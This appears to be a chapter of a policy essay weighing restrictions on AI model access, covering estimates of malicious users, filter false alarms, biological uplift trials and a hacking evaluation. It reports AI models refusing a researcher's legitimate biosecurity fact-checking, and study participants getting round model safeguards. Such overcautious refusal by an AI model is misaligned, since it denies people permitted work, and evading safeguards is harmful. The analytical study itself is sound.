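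Supporters of restriction can answer that this is a reason for countries to act together, and Chinese developers and officials seem to share some of their concerns. Z.ai released its next model, GLM-5.3, in stages, much as OpenAI had released GPT-2. According to Tse and colleagues, the company cited the risk of harmful uses and let vetted security partners test the model first. It then widened access and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. In the framework it wrote with the safety organisation Concordia AI, Z.ai says that open models may need extra caution at a lower level of ability than closed ones, and it lists biological threats and cyberattacks among the dangers that should stop a release.

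The Chinese government has been weighing controls too. In July 2026, officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the country's best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). That month, President Xi Jinping called for both openness and "controllability", and Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) concluded that the government hadn't yet decided how to balance them. In October, the government proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including language models. *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) reports that days later, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster said two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had registered to release models openly and license them abroad.

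According to the same account, the proposed controls would apply when a company transfers the technology or installs it on servers abroad, but not when foreigners use Chinese models through websites, apps or APIs. If the Chinese government were mainly worried about malicious foreign users, it would have little reason to exempt the easiest way of reaching a model. It seems to care more about who controls the technology. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) presents the proposal as a signal that the government could cut off the supply, not a decision to do so. Even if it did, anyone who had already downloaded GLM-5.2 could keep using it.

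## When a few dangerous users justify restricting everyone

The leading opponents of releasing model weights accept that most people who download them are decent, but base their argument on the few who are not. Whether disaster research applies to that argument depends on how rare dangerous people are, how much a model helps them, and how much damage one of them could do.

Writing rules for bad people while thinking well of people in general is much older than AI. In *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), the philosopher David Hume called it a just political maxim that "every man must be supposed a knave", and admitted it was odd that this could be true in politics but "false in fact". A developer who followed Hume could treat every user as a possible poisoner while believing that almost none of them would poison anyone.

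Hume's maxim was about people who hold power, though, so his reasons for it apply poorly to chatbot users. Hume thought people were more honest in private life than in public office, because politicians can count on their party's approval and soon learn to ignore everyone else's complaints. That is a better reason to suspect the companies and governments that control AI models than the people who use them.

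Hume's knave is also greedy rather than murderous. Hume wanted to divide power so that even a selfish politician would gain by serving the public. That incentive may work on someone who wants money or office, but it won't deter someone who wants to kill as many people as possible and doesn't mind dying.

### Bostrom's apocalyptic residual

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for people who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves, so the threat of prison doesn't deter them. They might act out of hatred, revenge, delusion or a wish to see what would happen.

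Bostrom imagines that in 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. No government could keep the method secret for long or confiscate all the glass. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would belong to the residual, the people who would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves. In a world of 8 billion people, that is more than 8,000, and each could destroy a city alone.

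The argument depends on how destructive the weapon is, as well as on the people who might use it. If a small nuclear bomb took five semi-skilled people a year to build, Bostrom thinks most cities might survive. If the same effort produced a germ that could kill billions, civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed.

Bostrom's most drastic remedy is constant surveillance of everyone, through cameras and microphones worn around the neck. More modest remedies include background checks in some laboratories and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies, which is similar to trusted access for AI models. Bostrom doesn't claim that a technology as dangerous as the imaginary bomb will ever appear, and leaves open whether mass surveillance would be worth its dangers. Bostrom quotes a warning that the system could pass to people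 who misuse it out of panic. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and points to the drawbacks of relying too much on governance.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has applied similar reasoning to AI and biology. Gizmodo's *Anthropic CEO Worries Humanity May Not Be Mature Enough for Advanced AI* quotes his fear that AI will raise a "disturbed loner", who wants to kill but lacks the discipline or skill, to the level of a virologist with a doctorate. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible. But in a passage in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he makes a claim about severity, worrying about the risk "added up across millions of people" and several years.

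### A formula for the added harm

A simple formula shows how the parts of a severity claim fit together:

expected added harm = N × q × s × H

N is the number of users, and q is the share of them with harmful intent. s is how much the model raises each such person's chance of success compared with the other tools they could use, and H is the harm from one success. A policy-maker's prior about users is an estimate of q.

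Suppose a model has 100 million users and one in 10 million of them, or 10 people, wants to cause a mass killing. If the model raises each person's chance of success by 1 in 1,000, the expected number of additional successful attacks is 0.01. If an attack would kill a million people, the expected harm is 10,000 deaths. This means about a 1% chance of a million additional deaths and a 99% chance of none.

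Now suppose the policy-maker overstated q a hundredfold, and only one user in a billion has such intentions. The expected harm falls to 100 deaths. An attack would still kill a million people, and the model would still help an attacker just as much, so the policy-maker was right about severity but overestimated the expected harm a hundredfold. Disaster research is therefore relevant even to severity claims, because some officials have greatly overestimated how many people would behave badly.

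The size of the error matters because restrictions also do harm. Suppose that over the same period, ordinary users would save 1,000 lives with the model, perhaps by getting better medical advice or repairing hospital software. If q is one in 10 million, withholding the model prevents 10,000 expected deaths but loses those 1,000 lives, so it is worth doing. If q is one in a billion, withholding the model prevents only 100 expected deaths and still loses the 1,000 lives, so it leads to more deaths than it prevents.

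A narrower rule could do better in both cases. If the danger comes almost entirely from advanced virology, a developer could block that subject and still save most of the 1,000 lives. Nearly all of the burden would fall on virologists.

Some people would rather accept 10,000 certain deaths than a 1% chance of losing a million people at once, perhaps because a catastrophe that large could bring down institutions as well. They can give H extra weight, but an accurate q then matters more, because any error in q is multiplied by a larger number.

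### Estimates for biological attacks

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Luca Righetti of the research organisation GovAI did a more detailed version of this calculation for individuals or very small groups who engineer a virus to start an epidemic. Righetti estimated how many people have the money and education to try, how many could make a virus in a laboratory, and how many of those could also obtain the materials and avoid the police. The calculation also included the share who would try in a given year, the chance that a release would grow into an epidemic, and the likely number of deaths.

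In Righetti's main scenario, AI enables another 10% of all science and engineering graduates to make an influenza virus, and also helps attackers plan. Without further safeguards, the annual chance of an epidemic from such an attack rises from 0.15% to 1.0%, and expected annual deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000. Eleven reviewers (six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records) gave median estimates of 2,000 and 8,000.

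Most of Righetti's increase comes from the number of people who could carry out the technical work, which rises from about 89,000 to 981,000. The share who would try stays the same for people with doctorates in laboratory biology and doubles from a very low starting point for everyone else.

That share is the closest thing in the model to q, and it is among the hardest parts to estimate. Righetti's central figures for the present are 0.3 people per million each year among the biologists, 0.03 among other science and engineering graduates, and 0.01 among the rest of the population, with ranges about a hundredfold wide. Righetti based these figures on comparable events. A database of attempts to obtain unconventional weapons yielded roughly two people with science degrees in 30 years who might have chosen an epidemic germ if they could have made one. Publicly known plots by Americans to kill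 a US president gave a rate about ten times higher. Some of the forecasters Righetti surveyed gave figures as high as 100 per million, but Righetti suspected they had misread the question.

A policy could depend on which of these numbers is used. Righetti values the 12,000 extra expected deaths at about $100 billion a year, the level at which OpenAI's safety framework classes a harm as severe. If the share who would try were a tenth as large and nothing else changed, the figure would be about $10 billion, well below that level.

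The true share could also be higher than the public record suggests. Police don't always publicise plots they stop. Only about eight incidents involving the poison ricin have become public in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. But some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intended to use it. Terrorism also comes in waves, and one widely reported attack may inspire others.

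A deeper problem with counting past attempts is that people seldom try what they expect to fail at. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* argues that bioterrorism has been rare mainly because the technology was out of reach, and that large numbers of people would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if it became widely available. If so, q rises as s rises, and a q measured while weapons were hard to make will be too low once they are easy to make. This weakens any reassuring historical figure. But no peaceful record could refute the argument, so anyone who uses it should say how many people they think would be motivated, and why.

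Other specialists think this debate focuses on the wrong people. Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, a biosecurity researcher, who say that the field is "overly focused on a single 'lone wolf virus terrorist'" and neglects states and organised groups. *Who Should We Fear More*, which models an attack as a chain of steps, partly supports this view. It finds that a powerful actor is the most likely culprit, even though weak actors are far more numerous. But as the number of necessary steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely culprits. If AI removes several steps, it becomes more reasonable to fear Amodei's loner.

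### When halving the number of attackers hardly helps

Bostrom gives a reason to doubt that harm is always proportional to q. If a technology let ordinary people kill on a huge scale, halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk of devastation by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows in advance whether it would take one attacker or many thousands to devastate civilisation. If one is enough, reducing the number of attackers from 8,000 to 4,000 achieves nothing.

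This is right about very easy weapons, but it doesn't apply to the example of 100 million users. The expected number of successful attacks in that example was 0.01, so halving the number of malicious users almost exactly halves the chance of a successful attack. If the expected number were 10 and attackers acted independently, halving the number of malicious users would only reduce the chance of at least one successful attack from 99.995% to 99.3%.

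Even for easy weapons, a hundredfold error in q, the estimate of how many people want to destroy the world, matters much more than a twofold one. Bostrom suggests treating each tenfold range for the number of attackers required as about equally likely. If the uncertainty covers six such ranges, halving q removes about 5% of the risk, which matches Bostrom's figure, and dividing it by a hundred removes about a third. A policy-maker who overestimated q a hundredfold would therefore still have overstated the danger substantially.

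### False alarms when harmful requests are rare

A developer can also release a model and screen what people ask it. How well screening works depends on the base rate, which is how common a trait or event is in the whole population.

Suppose users send a million requests, 10 of which are harmful, and a filter detects 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones. These numbers are hypothetical. The filter will catch 9 or 10 of the harmful requests and flag about 5,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 500 will be correct.

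The filter is accurate by ordinary standards, since it clears 99.5% of innocent requests. It produces so many false alarms because innocent requests outnumber harmful ones by 100,000 to one. About 5,200 of the million requests would have to be harmful for half the flags to be correct.

This arithmetic can also mislead the people who run the filter. A manager who takes each of 5,000 alerts for an attempted crime will overestimate the number of harmful requests by a factor of about 500, even if they didn't start with a low opinion of users. If the company then uses that count as its estimate of q, it will base its next restriction on the filter's mistakes.

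Whether 5,000 false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens to the people flagged. If the model declines to answer, 5,000 people lose an answer, and most can rephrase or look elsewhere. Closing 5,000 accounts would be much harder to defend. Bostrom supposes that the public might support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter after an easily made bomb had destroyed a few great cities. This filter would flag more than five hundred innocent requests for every harmful one, even though no comparable attack has happened.

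A second check helps a great deal. If human reviewers cleared 99% of the harmless requests and kept all the harmful ones, about 50 false alarms would remain beside 9 or 10 true ones. But the reviewers would have to read 5,000 people's conversations, which would reduce those people's privacy.

The filter also misses 5% of harmful requests, and a determined person can ask again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, 14 attempts would give slightly better than even odds of at least one success. On a company's own service, those attempts would also leave about 13 flags on one account, which would be hard for a reviewer to miss. If the person ran a downloaded model instead, nobody else would see the failed attempts.

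### Where the comparison with disasters holds

In both settings, people reason from vivid cases. Officials in New Orleans pictured armed gangs in the Superdome. Amodei's essay recounts the 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, in which the religious movement Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people. Unlike the massacres in the Superdome, the attack happened. It shows that some people want to kill strangers in large numbers, but gives almost no idea of how many such people there are. Aum was also an organised group rather than a loner, and according to Righetti it failed several times to produce biological agents such as anthrax before turning to sarin.

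The circular reasoning about quiet periods also applies to AI. A developer can avoid it only by looking at attempts at misuse, including failed ones, which it can partly see in its usage records.

In both settings, the people who make the rule avoid most of the harm it causes. Mayor Nagin was not among the people stranded on roofs when police stopped rescuing them. Staff at an AI company can keep using a model that the company withholds from everyone else. If they set q too high, strangers lose the benefits and few will ever know what they missed, but if they set it too low and an attack follows, everyone will know whom to blame. Even a fair-minded person in that position would be tempted to overestimate q.

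### Where it fails

Disaster researchers could observe people in the street, where the presence of neighbours probably discouraged theft. Someone who misuses an AI model may do it alone at home, without that restraint and where researchers can't study the behaviour as easily.

The populations are also very different in size. If one person in a million would commit mass murder, a city of 400,000 has a good chance of containing no such person, while a service with a billion users would have about 1,000. The field studies could not have detected people this rare. If 700 disaster studies had each covered 1,000 people and found no would-be mass murderer, the true rate could still, by a standard statistical rule, be as high as about four per million, which is above Righetti's estimates and even Bostrom's one in a million. So the finding that disaster victims mostly help one another neither supports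 nor contradicts those estimates.

Dangerous users of AI also have more time than looters. The emergency period of a disaster usually lasts days, and a looter can carry only a limited amount. Someone misusing a model can fail for months, learn from each failure and try again with a better model the next year. Small annual risks accumulate, so a 1% chance each year becomes nearly a 10% chance over ten years.

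The most important difference is whose behaviour decides the outcome. The success of a relief operation depends largely on what the typical resident does, and a few thieves can't ruin it. With a weapon that could kill a million people, the outcome depends on the worst person who has access to it, and the kindness of everyone else offers little protection. The disaster comparison is stronger for harms that do limited damage each time, such as fraud and harassment.

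A person can therefore accept the research on disasters and still be frightened of AI. The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman did much to popularise the benign view of the public, notably in the book *Humankind*. In November 2026, Bregman published *Yes, you should panic about AI*. Bregman used to think that young researchers working on the danger of rogue AI were wasting their talent, but now thinks that the people who made the most alarming forecasts have been right for a decade. Bregman fears AI systems that improve themselves until nobody can understand or control them. That fear doesn't require a change of opinion about ordinary people, and it doesn't justify keeping models from them in particular.

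### Whether distrust makes people behave worse

Following Hume's maxim carries a risk, because treating people as knaves can weaken their moral reasons for behaving well. In *Policies Designed for Self-Interested Citizens May Undermine "The Moral Sentiments"*, the economist Samuel Bowles (2008) reviewed 41 experiments and found that rewards and penalties often have this effect, which economists call crowding out. *More virtuous than we think*, a Brookings review of a later book by Bowles, points out that most policy-makers probably know people have mixed motives, but that under standard economic analysis they should plan for selfishness alone.

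Bowles's best-known example comes from six day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, that began fining parents who collected their children late. Parents then came late twice as often, and they continued to do so when the centres dropped the fine after 12 weeks. The fine seems to have led parents to see lateness as a service they could buy rather than a breach of their obligation to the teachers.

An experiment by Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld is closer to access rules because it tested control without payment. One player, the employee, chose how much to produce for another, the employer. Producing more cost the employee money and benefited the employer, who could either impose a minimum or leave the choice free. Employees produced less when there was a minimum, and most later agreed that imposing one was a sign of distrust. The employers who imposed a minimum had expected less of their employees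 from the start, and the rule helped to produce the low effort they feared. More than half of the employees they controlled did as little as possible.

People also respond to the motive they see behind a rule. In another experiment, by Ernst Fehr and Bettina Rockenbach, investors sent money to a partner and could threaten a fine if the partner returned too little. The threat reduced returns by 8% when the investor asked for an equal split, and by 38% when the investor tried to keep most of the gains. By analogy, users may accept a company's safety rule more readily if the company isn't also selling exemptions from it.

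Controls can persist even when they make people worse off overall. Bowles describes a Swiss experiment in which contracts with penalties reduced the total gains from work but more than doubled the employers' profits, at the employees' expense. An AI company could likewise profit from a restriction that does the public more harm than good.

But these experiments have serious limits as a guide to AI policy. Most were short games for money, and Bowles says a few hours in a laboratory are unlikely to reveal how people's values change. Some rules also strengthen good conduct. Students at Hokkaido University in Japan cooperated more when they knew others would be punished for not cooperating, because they no longer feared being taken advantage of. After Ireland introduced a small tax on plastic bags in 2002, use of the bags fell by 94%, and carrying one became shameful. Honest users might similarly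 welcome a rule that visibly stops fraudsters.

Crowding out is most plausible for small, common decisions. If a model keeps refusing a security researcher, the researcher may lie about why they are asking, borrow a colleague's approved account, or stop reporting flaws to the company. Each of these makes sorting users harder, because a developer who relies on what users say about themselves needs most of them to tell the truth. It is much less plausible that a refusal would turn an honest chemist into a mass murderer, so the experiments give little reason to remove the strictest limits on help with weapons.

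## Misuse evaluations and controlled trials with novices

To estimate how much harm a model might add, policy-makers need to know how much it raises an attacker's chance of success. Developers and governments try to measure this with misuse evaluations, which test how far a model could help someone trying to cause harm. In nearly all of these tests, a volunteer or an expert stands in for the attacker, or the model works alone, and the testers supply the harmful goal. The results can therefore show what people could do if they wanted to cause harm, but they don't measure how many people want to.

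### Questions, red teams, simulations and trials

The cheapest method is to give a model and human specialists the same hard questions and compare their scores. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites a virology test on which the leading model beat 94% of expert virologists. Such scores may understate the danger, because the model usually gets one attempt at each question, whereas a real user could ask follow-up questions for hours. They may also overstate it, because a novice can't always recognise a wrong answer. The questions don't assume an attacker, and a student whose experiment has failed might ask the same ones.

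In expert red-teaming, specialists pretend to be attackers and plan an operation with the model's help. They can think of approaches that a fixed list of questions would miss, but the results depend heavily on who takes part.

In a simulated task, the model tries to carry out an attack in a safe setting, such as an artificial company network. Some testers also use real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of Irregular's hard hacking challenges, compared with 17% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult class.

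Randomised trials come closest to measuring uplift, which is how much better a person performs with the model than with other available tools. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model, usually let both groups use the internet, and compare their performance. These trials are slow and expensive, and the models tested are often out of date by the time the results appear.

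### The biological studies of early 2024

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports a red-team study by RAND, an American research organisation. Teams of experts spent up to seven weeks planning biological attacks, some with only the internet and others with an AI model as well. Judges scored the feasibility of each plan on a nine-point scale. According to figures from AI CERTs, a certification company, teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. RAND concluded that the models of the time "did not measurably change the risk of such an attack". The highest-scoring team concentrated on getting round the models' safeguards, but one team's score is weak evidence because it depends so much on who is in the team.

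OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of 100 people working alone. Half were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and half had taken at least one university course in biology. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 and the internet, while the rest could use only the internet. Everyone answered written questions about five stages of creating a biological threat, and experts graded the answers without knowing who had used the model.

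GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 among the biologists and 0.25 among the students. Neither gain was statistically significant after OpenAI adjusted for the number of comparisons it had made. The two gains also aren't comparable, because the biologists had a version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the ordinary version and spent some time trying to get round its refusals.

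OpenAI required participants to pass a criminal background check and sign a confidentiality agreement, and the biologists worked under observation without their phones. It also kept the sample small, partly to limit how many people learned the material. These precautions were sensible, given what one person might do with the material, but they excluded some of the people most like those OpenAI was worried about.

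OpenAI found that dangerous biological information was easier to get online than it had expected. Because bioterrorism had still been historically rare, OpenAI inferred that the main obstacle was probably something else, such as access to a laboratory or expertise. Another possible explanation is that very few people want to commit bioterrorism. The study couldn't distinguish between these explanations, because OpenAI had given every participant the same task.

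### Novices in the laboratory and at the computer

Anthropic's 2025 trials had a more direct effect on policy. The company tested whether its Claude models helped novices with problems in acquiring biological weapons. Zhang and colleagues report that the models gave notable uplift, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. They also point out that earlier uplift studies had perhaps only 8 to 10 participants. In a group that size, one or two unusually able people can change the result a good deal, so small trials can justify a precaution but can't support a precise estimate.

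In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran a much larger trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on its 153 participants, who had little laboratory experience and were mostly undergraduates. They spent eight weeks on five tasks that together modelled how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence, and nobody taught them the methods. Everyone could use the internet, and about half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

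The preregistered main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Because so few people succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates was wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI seriously hindering people to it more than doubling their success rate. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

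There were some signs that AI helped. People with AI had higher success rates on four of the five tasks and got further through the intermediate steps. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups still rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

A panel of specialists and skilled forecasters had expected a far bigger effect, predicting that 12% of novices would succeed without AI and 27% with it. They overestimated both the novices' ability and how much AI would help them. This error concerned ability, not malice, but it would inflate an estimate of danger in the same way.

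Luca Righetti was a senior author of the trial. In his main bioterrorism scenario, AI enables another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make an influenza virus. The trial doesn't support so large an increase with the models of 2025, but it can't quite rule one out, since 2.62 times 6.6% is about 17%, an increase of just over 10 percentage points. Making influenza without a ready-made laboratory would presumably be harder than the trial's tasks.

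Better models would help novices who failed because of bad AI advice, but might not help much if the novices lacked hands-on skill. RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio reviewed the participants' notebooks and AI conversations to find out which had caused the failures. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that the models had often given wrong advice on a planning step that participants could do entirely at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people with AI as having requested the right materials, but only 29 went on to use an approach that could have worked. Twelve of those 29, or 41%, succeeded at the laboratory bench.

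According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial could find more uplift. The 41% figure may be too high for novices in general, since the people who planned correctly were probably more capable to begin with. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) go further and argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience offers little protection.

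Uplift was much greater when the tasks were done entirely on a computer. Zhang and colleagues, mostly from SecureBio and the AI data company Scale AI, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had also answered four of the question sets, and the novices with AI beat them on three, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models often did better alone than with a novice using them. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

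Both studies used models from around the middle of 2025, so their results probably differ mainly because the tasks did. A model can answer a written question for a novice, but in the laboratory the novice still has to keep the cells alive. A policy-maker who read only the computer study might think that AI had given novices the skills of a virologist, while one who read only the laboratory study might think it had made no difference.

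### Volunteers as stand-ins for attackers

Researchers cannot ethically recruit people who want to commit mass murder and give them a laboratory, so they use volunteers instead. These volunteers differ from real attackers in ways that could bias the results in either direction.

Volunteers may do worse than committed attackers because they have less time and less reason to persist. Active Site's participants worked four hours a day, could not study the subject at home, and could not ask another person for help. A committed attacker could spend years on the problem or recruit a biologist. Zhang and colleagues paid most participants in their written tasks by the hour, with no reward for good answers. They regarded this as an advantage because it removed a reason to cheat, but it also removed a reason to try very hard. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded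 an image for a model to examine, though this might have helped them.

In other respects, volunteers have it easier than real attackers. Active Site provided an equipped laboratory, the right materials (mixed in with irrelevant ones), safety training and a four-hour lesson in using AI. It also used models without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biological answers. A real attacker would have to buy equipment without attracting attention, and would risk arrest and infection. The participants attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average, which suggests more discipline than one would expect from the "disturbed loner" Anthropic's Dario Amodei fears.

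The difference between the two groups' success rates in a trial is more reliable than either rate alone, because both groups are volunteers and many of their peculiarities cancel out. They cancel completely only if a model helps an unmotivated volunteer as much as it helps someone determined to kill, which nobody has tested.

A severity claim also concerns rare individuals, whereas these trials measure averages. An average over 77 people is a fair guide to how the typical student would do with a chatbot, but a poor guide to what the most capable and persistent person among 100 million users could do. The few people whose success would matter most are very unlikely to have been in the sample.

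### A hacking test without a human attacker

In computer security, evaluators can now test a whole attack without volunteers. On 1 December 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, which it had built over five months with the security firm SpecterOps. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the network without human help, and that the institute had planted no weakness for them to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the following results.

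| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The conditions favoured the attacker in several ways, which Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists:

- The testers had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking.
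- The network had automated protection on its computers, but no human or AI defenders responded to the attack.
- One group of Windows security features was off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software had only the security updates available before September 2026.
- A setup error let the models reach protected systems more easily than AISI had intended.
- The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services that most organisations rely on.

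The test therefore doesn't show that a criminal could use the public version of ChatGPT to break into a bank, but it is still strong evidence of a rapid advance. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had been the first model to beat AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected Zero Energy to hold "for a lot longer". AISI had underestimated AI, whereas the forecasters in the Active Site trial had overestimated it, so experts who are wrong don't always exaggerate the danger.

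AISI told the models to take control of the research part of the network. It did not measure how much they could help a human attacker. But if a model can do the whole job for $168, the attacker's skill matters much less, and anyone who can get such a model without its safeguards becomes a possible attacker. The expected harm then depends more on the share of users with harmful intent, because lack of skill no longer stops most of them.

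### How test results become rules

AI companies tie their safeguards to what their models can do, and for biology they have paid most attention to novices. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) reported OpenAI's warning that its coming models would probably reach the high-risk class in its safety framework. The greatest concern was users with little or no scientific expertise. That year, both OpenAI and Anthropic set stricter biological safeguards to apply once a model could significantly help people with only a basic technical background.

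Concern about lone actors is also part of the reasoning behind the tests. OpenAI said it studied individuals in 2024 because individuals had carried out biological attacks before and can be hard to identify. Mouton and colleagues were concerned that AI is available to individuals and groups outside governments. OpenAI's top rating for hacking, "Critical", is based on the model's own capability. AISI said its results supported that rating for both Astra models.

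None of these thresholds includes an estimate of how many people would attempt an attack, but focusing on novices makes sense only with some assumption about that number. Experts are few, and many could already do much of the work without a model. Novices are so numerous that even a tiny malicious share might be several people. Anyone who adopts a threshold based on novices presumably believes that this share is large enough to matter.

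It is hard to decide how much uplift is too much without knowing how many novices attempt attacks. OpenAI said in 2024 that it didn't know what increase would be dangerous. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of completing an attack from 2% to 3%. If ten novices try every year, the model adds one successful attack every ten years on average. If one novice tries every ten years, it adds one every thousand years. Even a perfect trial would produce the same result in both cases, so a company can't work out where to set the threshold by improving its trials alone.

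Once a model reaches a threshold, its developer makes assumptions about particular users. OpenAI says that in its tests of attempts to get forbidden hacking help, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Astra also refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI has rated as higher risk. Restricting those accounts is fairer than treating every user as a suspect, provided that most of the higher-risk ratings are right, which is hard to achieve when harmful users are rare.

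These safeguards can also obstruct people who study the danger. Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia with about 15 years in and around biodefence, reviewed how far biosecurity tests are from estimating real-world risk. Turner (2026) recounts in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* that nearly every AI model used to check the review's facts refused some of the work because of the subject. Turner eventually checked the facts by hand instead.

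### Why evaluators leave intent out

Evaluators can reply that they hold intent constant on purpose, because a developer can measure what a model can do before releasing it but can't observe how the public uses it until afterward. OpenAI makes a related argument for prevention, saying it isn't acceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs" before deciding on safeguards.

This is a good defence of how evaluators design their tests. A laboratory trial would be worse if researchers mixed a guess about terrorists into its results. A reliable finding that a model adds nothing is reassuring however many people mean harm.

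The reply is less convincing when a model does give substantial help. Someone then has to judge how likely an attack is, and a test can't measure that likelihood if it assumes an attacker. People can easily go from thinking "a novice could do this" to thinking "novices will do this", especially officials who have just read a frightening test report. Officials in New Orleans misjudged how many people would commit violence, and better evidence of what residents were capable of would not have corrected that mistake.

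## Records of how people use and abuse AI systems

The designers of misuse tests supply the harmful goal, so estimating q, the share of users with harmful intent, requires evidence of what people do with AI models outside tests. AI companies have plenty of this evidence because every message to ChatGPT or Claude passes through the developer's computers, whereas disaster sociologists had to reach a flooded town before the traces disappeared. But the companies publish only summaries, which mostly count conversations, accounts or reports rather than people.

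### What people ask for

OpenAI's own study of ChatGPT, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), used software to sort about 1.1 million conversations by topic. Nearly 80% were requests for practical guidance, information or help with writing. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users by mid-2025, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study of conversations donated by people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan.

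These results are mundane and reassuring, but OpenAI's study sorted conversations by subject and had no category for harm, so "help with writing" could mean a wedding speech or a fraudulent email. *How People Use ChatGPT* points out that categories broad enough to cover hundreds of millions of conversations are too coarse to show what the conversations in a given country contain.

The sample is also too small to reveal the rarest and worst intentions. If one user in a million wanted to commit mass murder and used ChatGPT as much as everyone else, 1.1 million conversations would include about one conversation with such a user, and it would probably be about something other than murder.

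Anthropic studies conversations with a tool called Clio, which looks for patterns without employees having to read individual chats. A Claude model summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and Claude then describes each group, leaving out private details. *Clio* (2024) applied this method to a million conversations and found that programming was the most common use. To protect privacy, Clio drops groups that contain too few users, so its results would leave out someone like a lone poisoner.

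Clio is better at finding abuse that involves many accounts. It uncovered a network of automated accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. No single conversation in the network broke Anthropic's rules, and the abuse became visible only when Anthropic looked at the accounts together.

### What "toxic" messages show

Researchers outside AI companies rely on public collections of conversations. The best known is WildChat, whose creators offered free access to OpenAI's models to anyone who agreed to have their chats published. *WildChat* (2024) describes 1,009,245 conversations from 204,736 internet addresses, a rough proxy for the number of users.

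Two automated detectors searched these conversations for toxic language, including sexual, hateful and violent content. One flagged 8.12% of users' messages and the other 6.05%. At least one of them flagged 10.46%, but only 3.73% were flagged by both, so they agreed on little more than a third of the flagged messages. Since they disagree this much about language, neither is likely to be a reliable way to identify users' motives.

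The way researchers collect conversations also affects how much toxicity they find. *ShareChat* (2025), which examined chats that people had shared publicly, found that 2.9% of user messages were toxic, compared with 6.05% in WildChat and 3.08% in LMSYS-Chat-1M, another large collection. Publicly shared chats may understate toxicity, since people presumably don't share their most embarrassing conversations. WildChat may overstate it, because *Trust No Bot* (2024) suggests that its free access may have attracted people with sensitive or forbidden requests. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) adds that heavy users dominate WildChat and that it doesn't represent ChatGPT users in general.

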